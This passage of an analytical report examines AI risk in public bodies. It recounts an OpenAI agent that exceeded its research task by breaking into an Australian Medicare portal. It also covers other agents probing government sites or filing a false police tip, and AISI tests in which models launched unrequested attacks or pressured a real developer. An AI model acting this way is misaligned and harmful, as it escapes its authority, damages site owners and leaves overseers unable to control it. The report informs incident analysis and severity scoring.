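The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a private company should not be able to veto a mission by building limits into a model. The appeals court accepted that the fear of such a veto was reasonable. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In security terms, a model refusing a task in the middle of an operation is a failure of availability, whatever the supplier's reasons.

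Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way because he feared that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a judge in California found no meaningful threat to national security and called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation". If the Pentagon dislikes a supplier's terms, it can buy from someone else. A designation goes further by also stopping contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the department.

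The technical evidence about Anthropic's control over Claude was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The appeals court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited times the model had supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those refusals.

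Much of this reasoning would apply to other suppliers, since Google, OpenAI and xAI also train their models, put safeguards in them and can send updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. That could make suppliers more responsive to the military, but it could also discourage them from adding safeguards or being open about existing ones.

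OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts contain limits much like those Anthropic wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists bans on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepts some limits from suppliers. The two companies' terms may still differ in important ways, such as who interprets a ban and whether the supplier can enforce it through the model.

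## The Australian Medicare portal: an AI agent that exceeded its task

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian Medicare website while researching a question about public spending. The agent belonged to OpenAI, not to a government, and OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model at the time. Nobody had told the agent to break in, and no report mentions an outside attacker, so this was rogue behaviour.

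The case matters to public bodies because agents like this one visit their websites, and because governments use models from OpenAI and its competitors, including those on GenAI.mil. But the behavior of an experimental agent in a company's training runs is only indirect evidence of how an agent would behave when a public body runs it with its own login.

### From the break-in to the announcement

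Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, also ran the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where researchers could look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies. The portal was separate from the systems that handle people's claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

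OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reprints much of the company's statement, explains that OpenAI sets its models many such questions to train them to find and interpret public statistics. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

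The timeline below relies mainly on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
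| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw and inform the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
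| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

Most reports date the break-in to 18 June, which is consistent with the table because it was still 18 June in the United States.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) counts 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email. OpenAI took about 55 days to notice what its agent had done, and about 29 more to tell Australia. The company attributed the later delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave the inquiry a similar reason but conceded OpenAI should have sent a warning with whatever it knew. He also said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to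 KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The government was slow too. The email went unread for almost 36 hours until a daily check of the inbox, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An inbox for tips from strangers is a poor channel for an urgent warning, but an outsider who finds a flaw would naturally write to it.

Services Australia had not detected the break-in on its own. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

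### What the agent reached and what remains disputed

OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The agent used this access to read parts of the portal's program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file, which it read back. OpenAI later added that the agent had retrieved aggregate statistics and examined source code.

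The test file was harmless, but it shows the agent could write to a government server as well as read from it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent deleted data, gave itself continuing access, or accessed patient records. The last claim is credible because the portal held only totals.

OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of whether the agent obtained credentials (passwords or keys that open a system). In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had, but in a statement published 18 days later, it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Either the company learned more in the meantime or its first notice was careless. Stolen credentials could matter more than anything else the agent took if they opened other systems. However, Albanese said the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the network, according to Cyprus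 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

It is also unclear how plainly the portal had refused the agent. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese as saying that blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it had chosen to "scale the fence". OpenAI said only that the model had difficulty getting the information, and Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". An agent that overrides a clear refusal is more worrying than one that exploits a weakness without being refused. But even by OpenAI's account, the agent ran commands on someone else's server, which goes far beyond looking up a published statistic.

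Marles said that the agents' contacts with three other Australian agencies appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI's later statement described more than that:

- **Victorian Department of Health:** Agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. They retrieved survey totals and settings, some of which may not have been meant for the public.
- **New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research:** A model used the public crime map and received internal settings, job records and logs as well as statistics.
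- **Australian Institute of Health and Welfare:** Agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. The material they did download appears to have been public.

By the October hearing, the total had risen to at least five federal and state websites.

It is unclear whether the intrusion was legal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that the intrusion was lawful. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, as ITPro notes, though a prosecutor might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

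An official review could have answered some of these questions, but the government published only its 18 recommendations and kept the findings private, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that cites the Guardian. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber defences to be strong. Outsiders cannot check that conclusion, and it is hard to reconcile with a break-in that the portal's owner missed for 84 days. But the portal was an old system, and one neglected website is weak evidence about a whole country's defences. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, has asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site.

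### Agents on other governments' websites

Marles called the Medicare case the first of its kind reported to a government. AI companies' agents also misbehaved on government websites in other cases in 2026. The table combines details from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found two of the cases.

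| Website | What the agent did | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Read public information in ways OpenAI had not expected | OpenAI |
| US Census Bureau | Obtained public data using developer credentials it had found online | OpenAI |
| US Department of Education, civil rights office | Tried a simple hack, which failed | Transluce |
| Library and Archives Canada | Tried simple hacks on 28 May and 9 June, which apparently failed | Transluce |
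| Philadelphia police, unsolved murders | Submitted a false tip about a murder | Anthropic |

These incidents differ greatly in seriousness. The Census Bureau's data was public, so the agent's use of someone else's credentials exposed nothing secret. The Education Department said its reviews had found no effect on its website or databases. In Philadelphia, Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anyone could fill in the police form, so the agent could misuse it without exploiting a security flaw. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police.

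Transluce could not confidently link the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had traced to the company. The Tribune's *OpenAI says its models interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways* reports that Transluce also found agents misusing websites of the Justice and Commerce departments and five US states, but could not identify who ran every agent. OpenAI said most of the activity it had reviewed was agents reading public pages to answer routine questions.

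According to these accounts, the agencies that owned the websites did not discover any of the incidents. This is understandable because an agent reading public pages looks much like any other visitor, and failed hacking attempts are so common that a website's staff may ignore them. The AI company has better evidence because it can record the agent's task and every step the agent took.

Even with those records, searching afterwards is expensive. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Monitoring agents while they run is much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that new real-time alarms had let OpenAI warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours.

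Even when the company detects a problem, the government still depends on that company's honesty and diligence. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. This evidence is useful, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Transluce's findings are more reassuring in this respect because they show that an independent group can sometimes trace such agents from data on the open web.

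### How a blocked task can lead to a break-in

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a page or running a short program, and software carries it out. The software then adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes another action. If a page returns an error, the agent tries a different search, then a different site, then perhaps a different way of requesting the same data. This persistence makes an agent useful, since most research involves dead ends.

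An AI agent can mistake a prohibition for an ordinary dead end, because "access denied" and "page moved" are both short messages that appear when an action has failed to produce the answer. A person would normally understand that a locked page has an owner who wants people kept out. A model may have learned this too, but that knowledge has to outweigh its training to finish the task. In the cases Transluce examined, agents were often trying to answer ordinary questions, and some began probing for security flaws after conventional methods failed.

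This process can happen without the agent being hostile towards the website or adopting a new goal. OpenAI says that its agent was still looking for the spending figure once it was inside the Medicare portal. The agent pursued its original goal by means its developers had not expected.

Training can strengthen this tendency. In reinforcement learning, a common method for training agents, software scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and an honest report that the data is unavailable earns 0. If an agent has exhausted the public sources and breaking into a site would give it a 5% chance of finding the answer, breaking in earns 0.05 points on average, which is more than it would earn by stopping.

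A penalty for break-ins helps only if someone detects them. Let *p* be the chance that a break-in produces the answer, *d* the chance that monitoring catches it, and *c* the penalty in points. Breaking in scores better than stopping whenever

*p* > *d* × *c*.

If a break-in has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 0.05) and the penalty is 1 point, monitoring must catch at least 5% of break-ins to remove the advantage. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the Medicare break-in when it happened, so a penalty based on that monitoring would not have applied. A developer could also reward the agent for stopping. If an honest "not publicly available" earned 0.2 points, stopping would beat a 5% chance of success even with no monitoring.

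The numbers in this example are invented. The public accounts do not describe how OpenAI scored the task, and the scoring may have had nothing to do with the break-in. But the example shows how a developer can train an agent to break rules without anyone intending it.

### A controlled measurement

Controlled tests can measure how often a model behaves this way. Incidents alone cannot, because nobody knows how many agents met a similar obstacle and stopped. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one such test in September 2026.

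The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with something they rely on, such as a software package. Nobody had asked the model for this attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated the whole environment, so the attacks harmed no real system. It tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous hacking activity.

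The 29% figure comes from one test environment and a model without filters that the public version has, so it does not show how often Astra attacks somebody during ordinary office tasks. It is a better guide to what may happen when such filters are missing or fail. The Medicare agent also ran without the full set of safeguards.

The difference between the two models is harder to interpret because the figures count only completed attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted fewer attacks, or it may have attempted as many and failed more often. In the second case, the newer model is no more likely to exceed its task but is better at carrying out the attack. Either way, a targeted agency would face more successful attacks from the newer model.

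A separate AISI test suggests that telling an agent to stop may not be enough. AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network and retrieve data. When its first efforts failed, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software developer into approving malware. Anthropic said the model was "very difficult to shift" from this attack, even after it learned that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Unlike the Medicare agent, Mythos 5 was told to hack something from the start, so the test is weaker evidence about agents with ordinary research tasks. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

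### Rogue machines or careless companies

Critics of the AI industry argue that many of these incidents were security lapses by the companies and that talk of machines escaping control is misleading. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) made a similar argument in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about incidents the company had disclosed in July. He blamed flawed security practices and "improper sandboxing", a failure to isolate the models from outside systems.

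This explanation fits several incidents well. Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real organisations during security tests. In Anthropic's tests, the models had instructions to break into a fictional target. A misconfigured test environment gave Meta's model access to the internet, and the testing company, Irregular, said this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes it for the test target is doing roughly what its testers asked.

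OpenAI's fixes also suggest that it had been careless in the Medicare case. It now blocks live internet access in these research environments and gives agents stored copies of web pages instead. It has added network restrictions and says its current monitoring would have detected the break-in and alerted staff. These precautions are fairly ordinary, and the company could have taken them before it gave an experimental model web access. Services Australia was also at fault, since the portal contained a flaw that an unsophisticated attack could exploit.

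The lapses allowed the agent to reach and enter the portal, but the break-in also required an agent disposed to try. OpenAI had not told the agent to hack anything, and its web access was a deliberate part of the research task. A conventional program that downloads statistics could have had the same access to the same flawed portal for years without breaking in, because it would have reported an error and stopped.

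The word "rogue" is accurate if it means only that the agent exceeded its authority, but misleading if it suggests that the agent escaped from a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. OpenAI chose to run the model with reduced safeguards and could have monitored it more closely.

Australia's planned response also puts responsibility on companies. Albanese said on 10 November that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could apply even if nobody at a company intended its agent to break in. OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government plans to introduce the legislation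 in 2027.

A reporting duty covers only what a company detects. OpenAI could not have reported the Medicare break-in in June or July because it did not know about it then. A strict deadline might discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents. HeadTopics describes a plan to give companies some protection from penalties when they report promptly, which could make them less reluctant to look.

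### An agent with official credentials

All the agents identified in these incidents belonged to AI companies, so applying the lesson to a government's own agent involves some guesswork. There are good reasons to expect fewer incidents in a government office. A public body would normally buy a finished product with its safeguards switched on and use it for a small set of known tasks. The agent would no longer be rewarded for finding answers, although habits from training can persist. It would also meet fewer obstacles if it had proper access to the records it needed.

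Such incidents seem to be rare even in training. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. These figures give only a rough idea of the rate, because many runs may have affected the same organisation and the review was unfinished. The runs also included tasks that gave the agent no obstacle and no opportunity to exceed its task, and AISI's test shows that the rate can be high in a particular setting.

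An official agent that exceeds its task may do more harm than the Medicare agent did. For example, the fictional benefits office might upgrade its assistant to an agent that can complete cases. If a claimant's file lacked the proof of income needed to finish the case, the agent could search the other 40,000 files, find an old payslip in the file of the claimant's former partner, and use it to set the new payment. It would not have to break into anything, because its service account is allowed to open every file. The case would be complete, but the payment would be wrong, and another person's private record would have influenced a legal decision.

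The Medicare agent had to exploit a flaw, which left unusual activity for investigators to find. The benefits office's agent would leave only a log of valid logins and permitted searches. To notice a problem, someone would have to ask why it opened that file, and an office that processes thousands of cases a week may have nobody with time to check.

Unlike Services Australia, a public body that owns the agent can read its records without waiting for an email from a company, narrow its permissions and switch it off. But it can copy OpenAI's main repair, using stored copies of web pages, only if the agent does nothing but research. An agent that updates cases or makes payments has to work on live records.

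## How to score severity before anything has happened

In the Medicare case, investigators could work from what the agent had done. The fictional benefits office has had no incident, so it has to decide how much protection its assistant needs, and whether to give it more powers, based on what could go wrong.

The office could use any of three methods. US federal agencies use FIPS 199 (NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, 2004) to rate the harm that a breach of a system or its information would cause. Software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score individual flaws from 0 to 10. CORTEX, a research proposal, combines seven ratings of an AI system into one number.

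### Severity, likelihood and exposure

Severity is only how bad the consequences of a failure would be, while likelihood is how probable the failure is over some period. Exposure covers who can reach the system and how many people and records it can reach. If the assistant disclosed the new address of a woman who had left a violent husband, the failure would be very severe even if it happened once in ten years. The office's exposure is high because any stranger can email it and the service account can open every case file.

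Many assessors merge severity, exposure and likelihood into a single "risk" level, which hides which of them a repair changes. Restricting the service account to one file at a time would reduce exposure, but disclosing any one address would be as severe as before. A better filter for hostile emails would reduce only the likelihood of an attack.

Likelihood is the hardest of the three to estimate before launch. The office can check the assistant's permissions to see what it could reach, but it has no comparable record for predicting how often strangers will send hostile emails or how often the model will follow the instructions in them.

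NIST had to separate these ideas too when it wrote FIPS 199. According to Route Fifty's *Feds finalize standards for rating security risk* (2004), the draft had three levels of risk, which NIST changed to three levels of impact after comments about threats and risk assessment. A FIPS 199 rating therefore describes only severity, and NIST tells agencies to combine it with information about vulnerabilities and threats when they assess risk.

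### FIPS 199: rating what the office could lose

An agency that follows FIPS 199 rates the potential impact of losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each kind of information in a system. The impact is low if the loss would have a limited effect on the agency's work, its assets or individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, which includes loss of life. Privacy counts as part of confidentiality.

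The benefits office might fill in the ratings like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case files and incoming mail | High | Moderate | Low | A leaked address could lead to a killing |
| Guidance manual | Low | Moderate | Low | A false page could spoil many letters |
| Drafts | High | Moderate | Low | A wrong letter could cost a claimant money |
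| Logs | High | Low | Low | They hold copies of the same personal data |
| Whole assistant | High | Moderate | Low | |

The availability rating is low because caseworkers could still open files and write letters if the assistant stopped working. The case system itself would deserve a higher one.

In the last row, each objective takes the highest value, or "high water mark", among the kinds of information. Knox Systems, a company that sells compliance services, quotes this rule from the standard. Agencies then rate the whole system at the highest of the three results, which makes the assistant a high-impact system.

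A stricter assessor could rate integrity as high, because a family that wrongly loses housing support may be evicted. Caseworkers check every draft, but this should not lower the rating, because the checks reduce the chance that a wrong letter goes out, not the harm it would do.

The method is quick and counts harm to claimants as well as to the office. Its main weakness is that three levels are too few to distinguish systems well. An assistant that could open only one case file would still be high-impact, since one address is enough to get someone killed. An agent that could stop payments to all 40,000 households would get the same rating. FIPS 199 can justify strong protection for the benefits office's assistant, but the rating would stay high whether the office narrowed the assistant's access or gave it new powers.

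### CVSS and the two scores for EchoLeak

CVSS applies to a particular flaw in a particular product. EchoLeak, the attack that used instructions hidden in an email, has two official CVSS scores. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 (high). The GCVE record lists all the ratings behind each score.

| Base metric | What it measures | Microsoft | NVD |
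|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can strike from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker does not control | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to do something | None | None |
| Scope | Whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component | Changed | Unchanged |
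| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High | High |
| Integrity | Tampering with data | Low | None |
| Availability | Loss of service | None | None |

Microsoft and NVD agree on six of the eight metrics and disagree on scope and integrity.

The formula, which appears in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, turns each rating into a number. The first four metrics produce an exploitability score, which for both versions of EchoLeak is

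8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

The three kinds of loss produce an impact base, *B*. A high loss counts as 0.56, a low loss as 0.22 and no loss as 0:

*B* = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability).

The rest of the calculation depends on scope:

- If scope is unchanged, impact is 6.42 × *B*, and the score is impact plus exploitability.
- If scope has changed, impact is 7.52 × (*B* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*B* − 0.02)¹⁵, and the score is 1.08 times the sum of impact and exploitability.

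In both cases the maximum is 10 and the result is rounded up to one decimal place.

With NVD's ratings, *B* is 0.56 and impact is 3.60, so the score is 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5. With Microsoft's ratings, *B* is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657 and impact is 4.72. The score is then 1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89), or 9.3. Changing one rating at a time shows how much each disagreement contributes:

| Scope | Integrity loss | Score |
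|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NVD) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for somewhat more of the gap than integrity, and the flaw counts as critical only with both of Microsoft's choices.

Neither organisation explains its choices in the public record, but both sets are defensible. Scope changes when a flaw in one component harms another component managed by a different security authority, according to the definition reproduced in CVE Find's *CVE-2020-1733*. Copilot was the flawed component, and the attacker wanted emails and files held elsewhere. But Microsoft runs Copilot and hosts those emails and files, so an analyst could reasonably treat them as one system. The attacker influenced the text of Copilot's answer, which supports rating the integrity loss as low. NVD's rating fits the one-sentence public description,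 which mentions only information disclosure.

Scope has caused trouble before, and FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, rewrote its explanation of the term for version 3.1 to make it clearer, according to its *User Guide*. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* shows that version 4 rates the vulnerable system and subsequent systems separately.

Microsoft and NVD both rate user interaction as "none", which is also open to question because EchoLeak worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question. The rating is reasonable if the metric covers only unusual actions, such as clicking a strange link. If an ordinary question counted as interaction, NVD's score would fall to 6.5, which is medium, and Microsoft's to 8.2.

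### What the base score leaves out

The published numbers are base scores. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, a base score reflects characteristics of a flaw that stay constant over time and assumes the "reasonable worst case" across the places where people use the product. An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances, and this can matter more than the dispute between Microsoft and NVD. If the benefits office used Copilot and marked confidentiality as especially important, NVD's 7.5 would rise to 9.3 and Microsoft's 9.3 would rise to 10. If the office kept only published documents in its Microsoft account, it could mark confidentiality as unimportant, and NVD's score would drop to 5.7.

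A base score also doesn't measure how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Microsoft gave the later Copilot flaw that STAR Labs recorded in October 2025 the same ratings as EchoLeak, so both score 9.3. But the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that estimates the chance of exploitation within 30 days, gave the later flaw a 0.5% chance. Its estimate for EchoLeak on 16 November 2026 was 7.2%.

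Even the 7.2% is hard to take literally, because Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak for all customers 18 months earlier. The estimate may reflect the attention the flaw received more than any remaining danger.

FIRST warns against using the CVSS base score alone. Its guidance, reproduced in *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, recommends a fuller risk assessment that includes exposure and threat, which CVSS does not cover.

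### Why CVSS suits a flaw better than a tendency to err

EchoLeak fits CVSS fairly well because it had an attacker, a vulnerable product and a fix, none of which were present in the case of MyCity's false answers. To score the chatbot, an assessor would have to state what privileges the attacker needed, even though the user was a shopkeeper asking an honest question.

CVSS also has no metric for error rate. A chatbot that misstates the law in one answer in ten would get the same ratings as one that does so in one in 10,000. For a public body, that difference may determine whether the chatbot is worth running.

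The impact metrics are also too narrow, because they measure damage to a software component and its data. They leave out the harm to a tenant who loses an apartment because a landlord followed MyCity's advice.

CVSS can score a single chain of flaws that uses prompt injection, such as EchoLeak, and the score can fall once the supplier fixes it. The underlying weakness to prompt injection remains, but it has no entry of its own in the vulnerability databases. An office that counts the open entries for its assistant could find none and wrongly conclude that it has no injection problem.

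Industries can add their own metrics to CVSS. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes a standard way to do this for sectors such as health and car-making. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has proposed such an extension for AI agents, called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Assessors start with a CVSS score, then rate traits that can make a flaw in an agent more dangerous, including how independently the agent acts, what tools it can use, what it remembers and how unpredictable it is.

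These additions would give different scores to two systems that CVSS might score alike. They would add little to the score for a flaw in the benefits office's assistant, which only writes drafts, but the same flaw in an agent that completes cases would score much higher. However, AIVSS still starts from a vulnerability, so it is poorly suited to scoring ordinary false answers, and its ratings for traits such as independence are matters of judgement.

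### CORTEX and the meaning of its decimals

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tried to cover errors and attacks with one method. They sorted reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, into 29 kinds of vulnerability. Each kind receives a likelihood (*L*) based on how often it appears in the database and an impact (*I*) based on the researchers' scale, both out of 5. A formula then converts the product into a number between 0 and 1. The published results show that the researchers first divided *L* × *I* by 25, its maximum:

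*U* = 1 − e^(−3 × *L* × *I* ÷ 25).

The final score adds five modifiers that describe the system and its setting:

Score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*.

The table gives the researchers' values for a general-purpose public chatbot. The last column gives the ranges from their paper that seem to fit the benefits office best.

| Modifier | What it describes | General chatbot | Benefits assistant |
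|---|---|---|---|
| *C*, context | How sensitive the use is for society | 0.70 | 0.75–0.85 |
| *G*, governance | How much regulation applies | 0.75 | 0.85–1.00 |
| *T*, technical surface | How open the system is to attack | 0.60 | 0.70–0.80 |
| *E*, environment | How public or critical the setting is | 0.70 | 0.80–0.90 |
| *R*, residual risk | How much risk the safeguards leave | 0.60 | 0.70–0.80 |

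For prompt injection, the researchers set likelihood at 5 and impact at 4. *U* is then 0.909 and contributes 0.318 to the score. The general chatbot's modifiers add 0.438, for a total of 0.756, which is in the "high" tier (0.70 to 0.84).

The researchers then varied the inputs at random 1,000 times. The median score for prompt injection was 0.755, and 90% of the scores were at or below 0.771. The spread is narrow because the researchers let likelihood and impact vary by only 10% and gave the modifiers standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.05, so it does not show that the score is precise. If a second expert rated *C* at 0.80 instead of 0.70, the score would rise by 0.015, more than the simulation's standard deviation of 0.012.

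Estimates of likelihood also rest on weak data. Muhammad and colleagues write that they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the 29 groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624. Either total would cover only reported failures, so it would miss leaks that nobody noticed and wouldn't show how often failures happen in an office like this one.

The modifiers add the same 0.438 to every vulnerability of the general chatbot, so one with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, and the highest possible score is 0.770. No vulnerability can therefore fall in the "minimal" tier (below 0.30) or the "critical" tier (0.85 and above). The modifiers also can't change how one system's vulnerabilities rank against each other, which depends only on *L* × *I*. Six quite different failures, including prompt injection, deepfakes and leaks of personal data, tie at 0.756.

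Multiplying likelihood by impact also gives a constant nuisance (5 × 1) the same score as a rare disaster (1 × 5). The researchers' curve makes the worst combinations harder to tell apart, although they say it makes them stand out. Raising *L* × *I* from 0 to 5 adds 0.45 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.04.

The governance modifier, *G*, is especially awkward for a public body. The researchers use it to reflect how closely regulators will examine a system, and they give higher values to systems with audited management processes. A higher *G* raises the risk score, so if the benefits office introduced outside audits, its assistant would appear more dangerous unless the assessor lowered another modifier to compensate.

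The ranges in the table give the assistant a prompt injection score between 0.81 and 0.89. A score of 0.81 is "high", which calls for continuous monitoring and internal audits, while 0.89 is "critical", which calls for immediate mitigation. An assessor who rated the office's logs and the caseworkers' checks more highly could set *R* at 0.40 and reach 0.77. Assessors who agree on the facts could therefore disagree about whether the office needs immediate mitigation.

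Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that impact scores depend heavily on expert judgement. Such scores can still be useful if one team applies the same method to many systems, because the team has to state its assumptions and others can challenge them. But the scores are not precise enough to show that a system at 0.756 is riskier than one at 0.743. The office would lose very little by reporting only the tier and the two or three judgements that put the assistant there.

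### When a rating creates duties

Some official ratings determine what a public body must do. After a US agency categorises a system under FIPS 199, it must choose matching safeguards from a NIST catalogue (NIST, 2006). A higher rating means more safeguards, documents and cost, so the agency has a reason to argue for a lower one.

Governments have added categories specifically for AI. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 treats a federal AI use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who run it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system or obtain a waiver.

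Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has four impact levels. A federal department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the level depends on how serious the effects on people could be, how long they could last and how easily they could be reversed. Higher levels have stricter requirements for review, explanation and approval. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

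Whether the benefits office's assistant is high-impact under the American definition may depend on how carefully caseworkers check its drafts. The office could argue that it is not, because a caseworker reads each draft and a letter explaining why a payment fell is not itself a decision. But if caseworkers have so many letters that they approve drafts almost unread, the assistant's output has become the principal basis for what the office tells people. To classify the assistant honestly, the office needs evidence of how often caseworkers change drafts, not just a policy requiring them to check.

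These categories also concern decisions more than confidential information. An assistant that drafts routine replies could fall outside them and still leak 40,000 files. FIPS 199 would rate that assistant as high because of those files, so a public body needs both kinds of rating.

### A scoring sheet for the benefits assistant

Xavier recommends classifying each public-sector use of AI by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and the reversibility of an error. The sheet below covers reversibility and adds four questions that staff can mostly answer from the system's permissions and logs. It deliberately leaves out likelihood, and the assessor answers each question for the worst failure that could plausibly happen.

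| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data can it reach? | Public pages | One person's file | Many people's files | **3:** 40,000 case files and the shared mailbox |
| What can it do? | Write drafts | Send messages or change records | Make payments or decisions with legal force | **1:** it writes only to the drafts folder |
| How many people could one fault affect? | One | Up to a few hundred | Thousands | **3:** a false page in the manual or a leak could affect thousands of claimants |
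| Can the office reverse the harm? | Yes, fully | Partly, with money or effort | No | **3:** it can correct a letter but cannot make an address secret again |
| How long before someone notices? | Before any harm | Days or weeks | Months, or never | **3:** a caseworker may spot a bad draft at once, but a leak could look like normal use |

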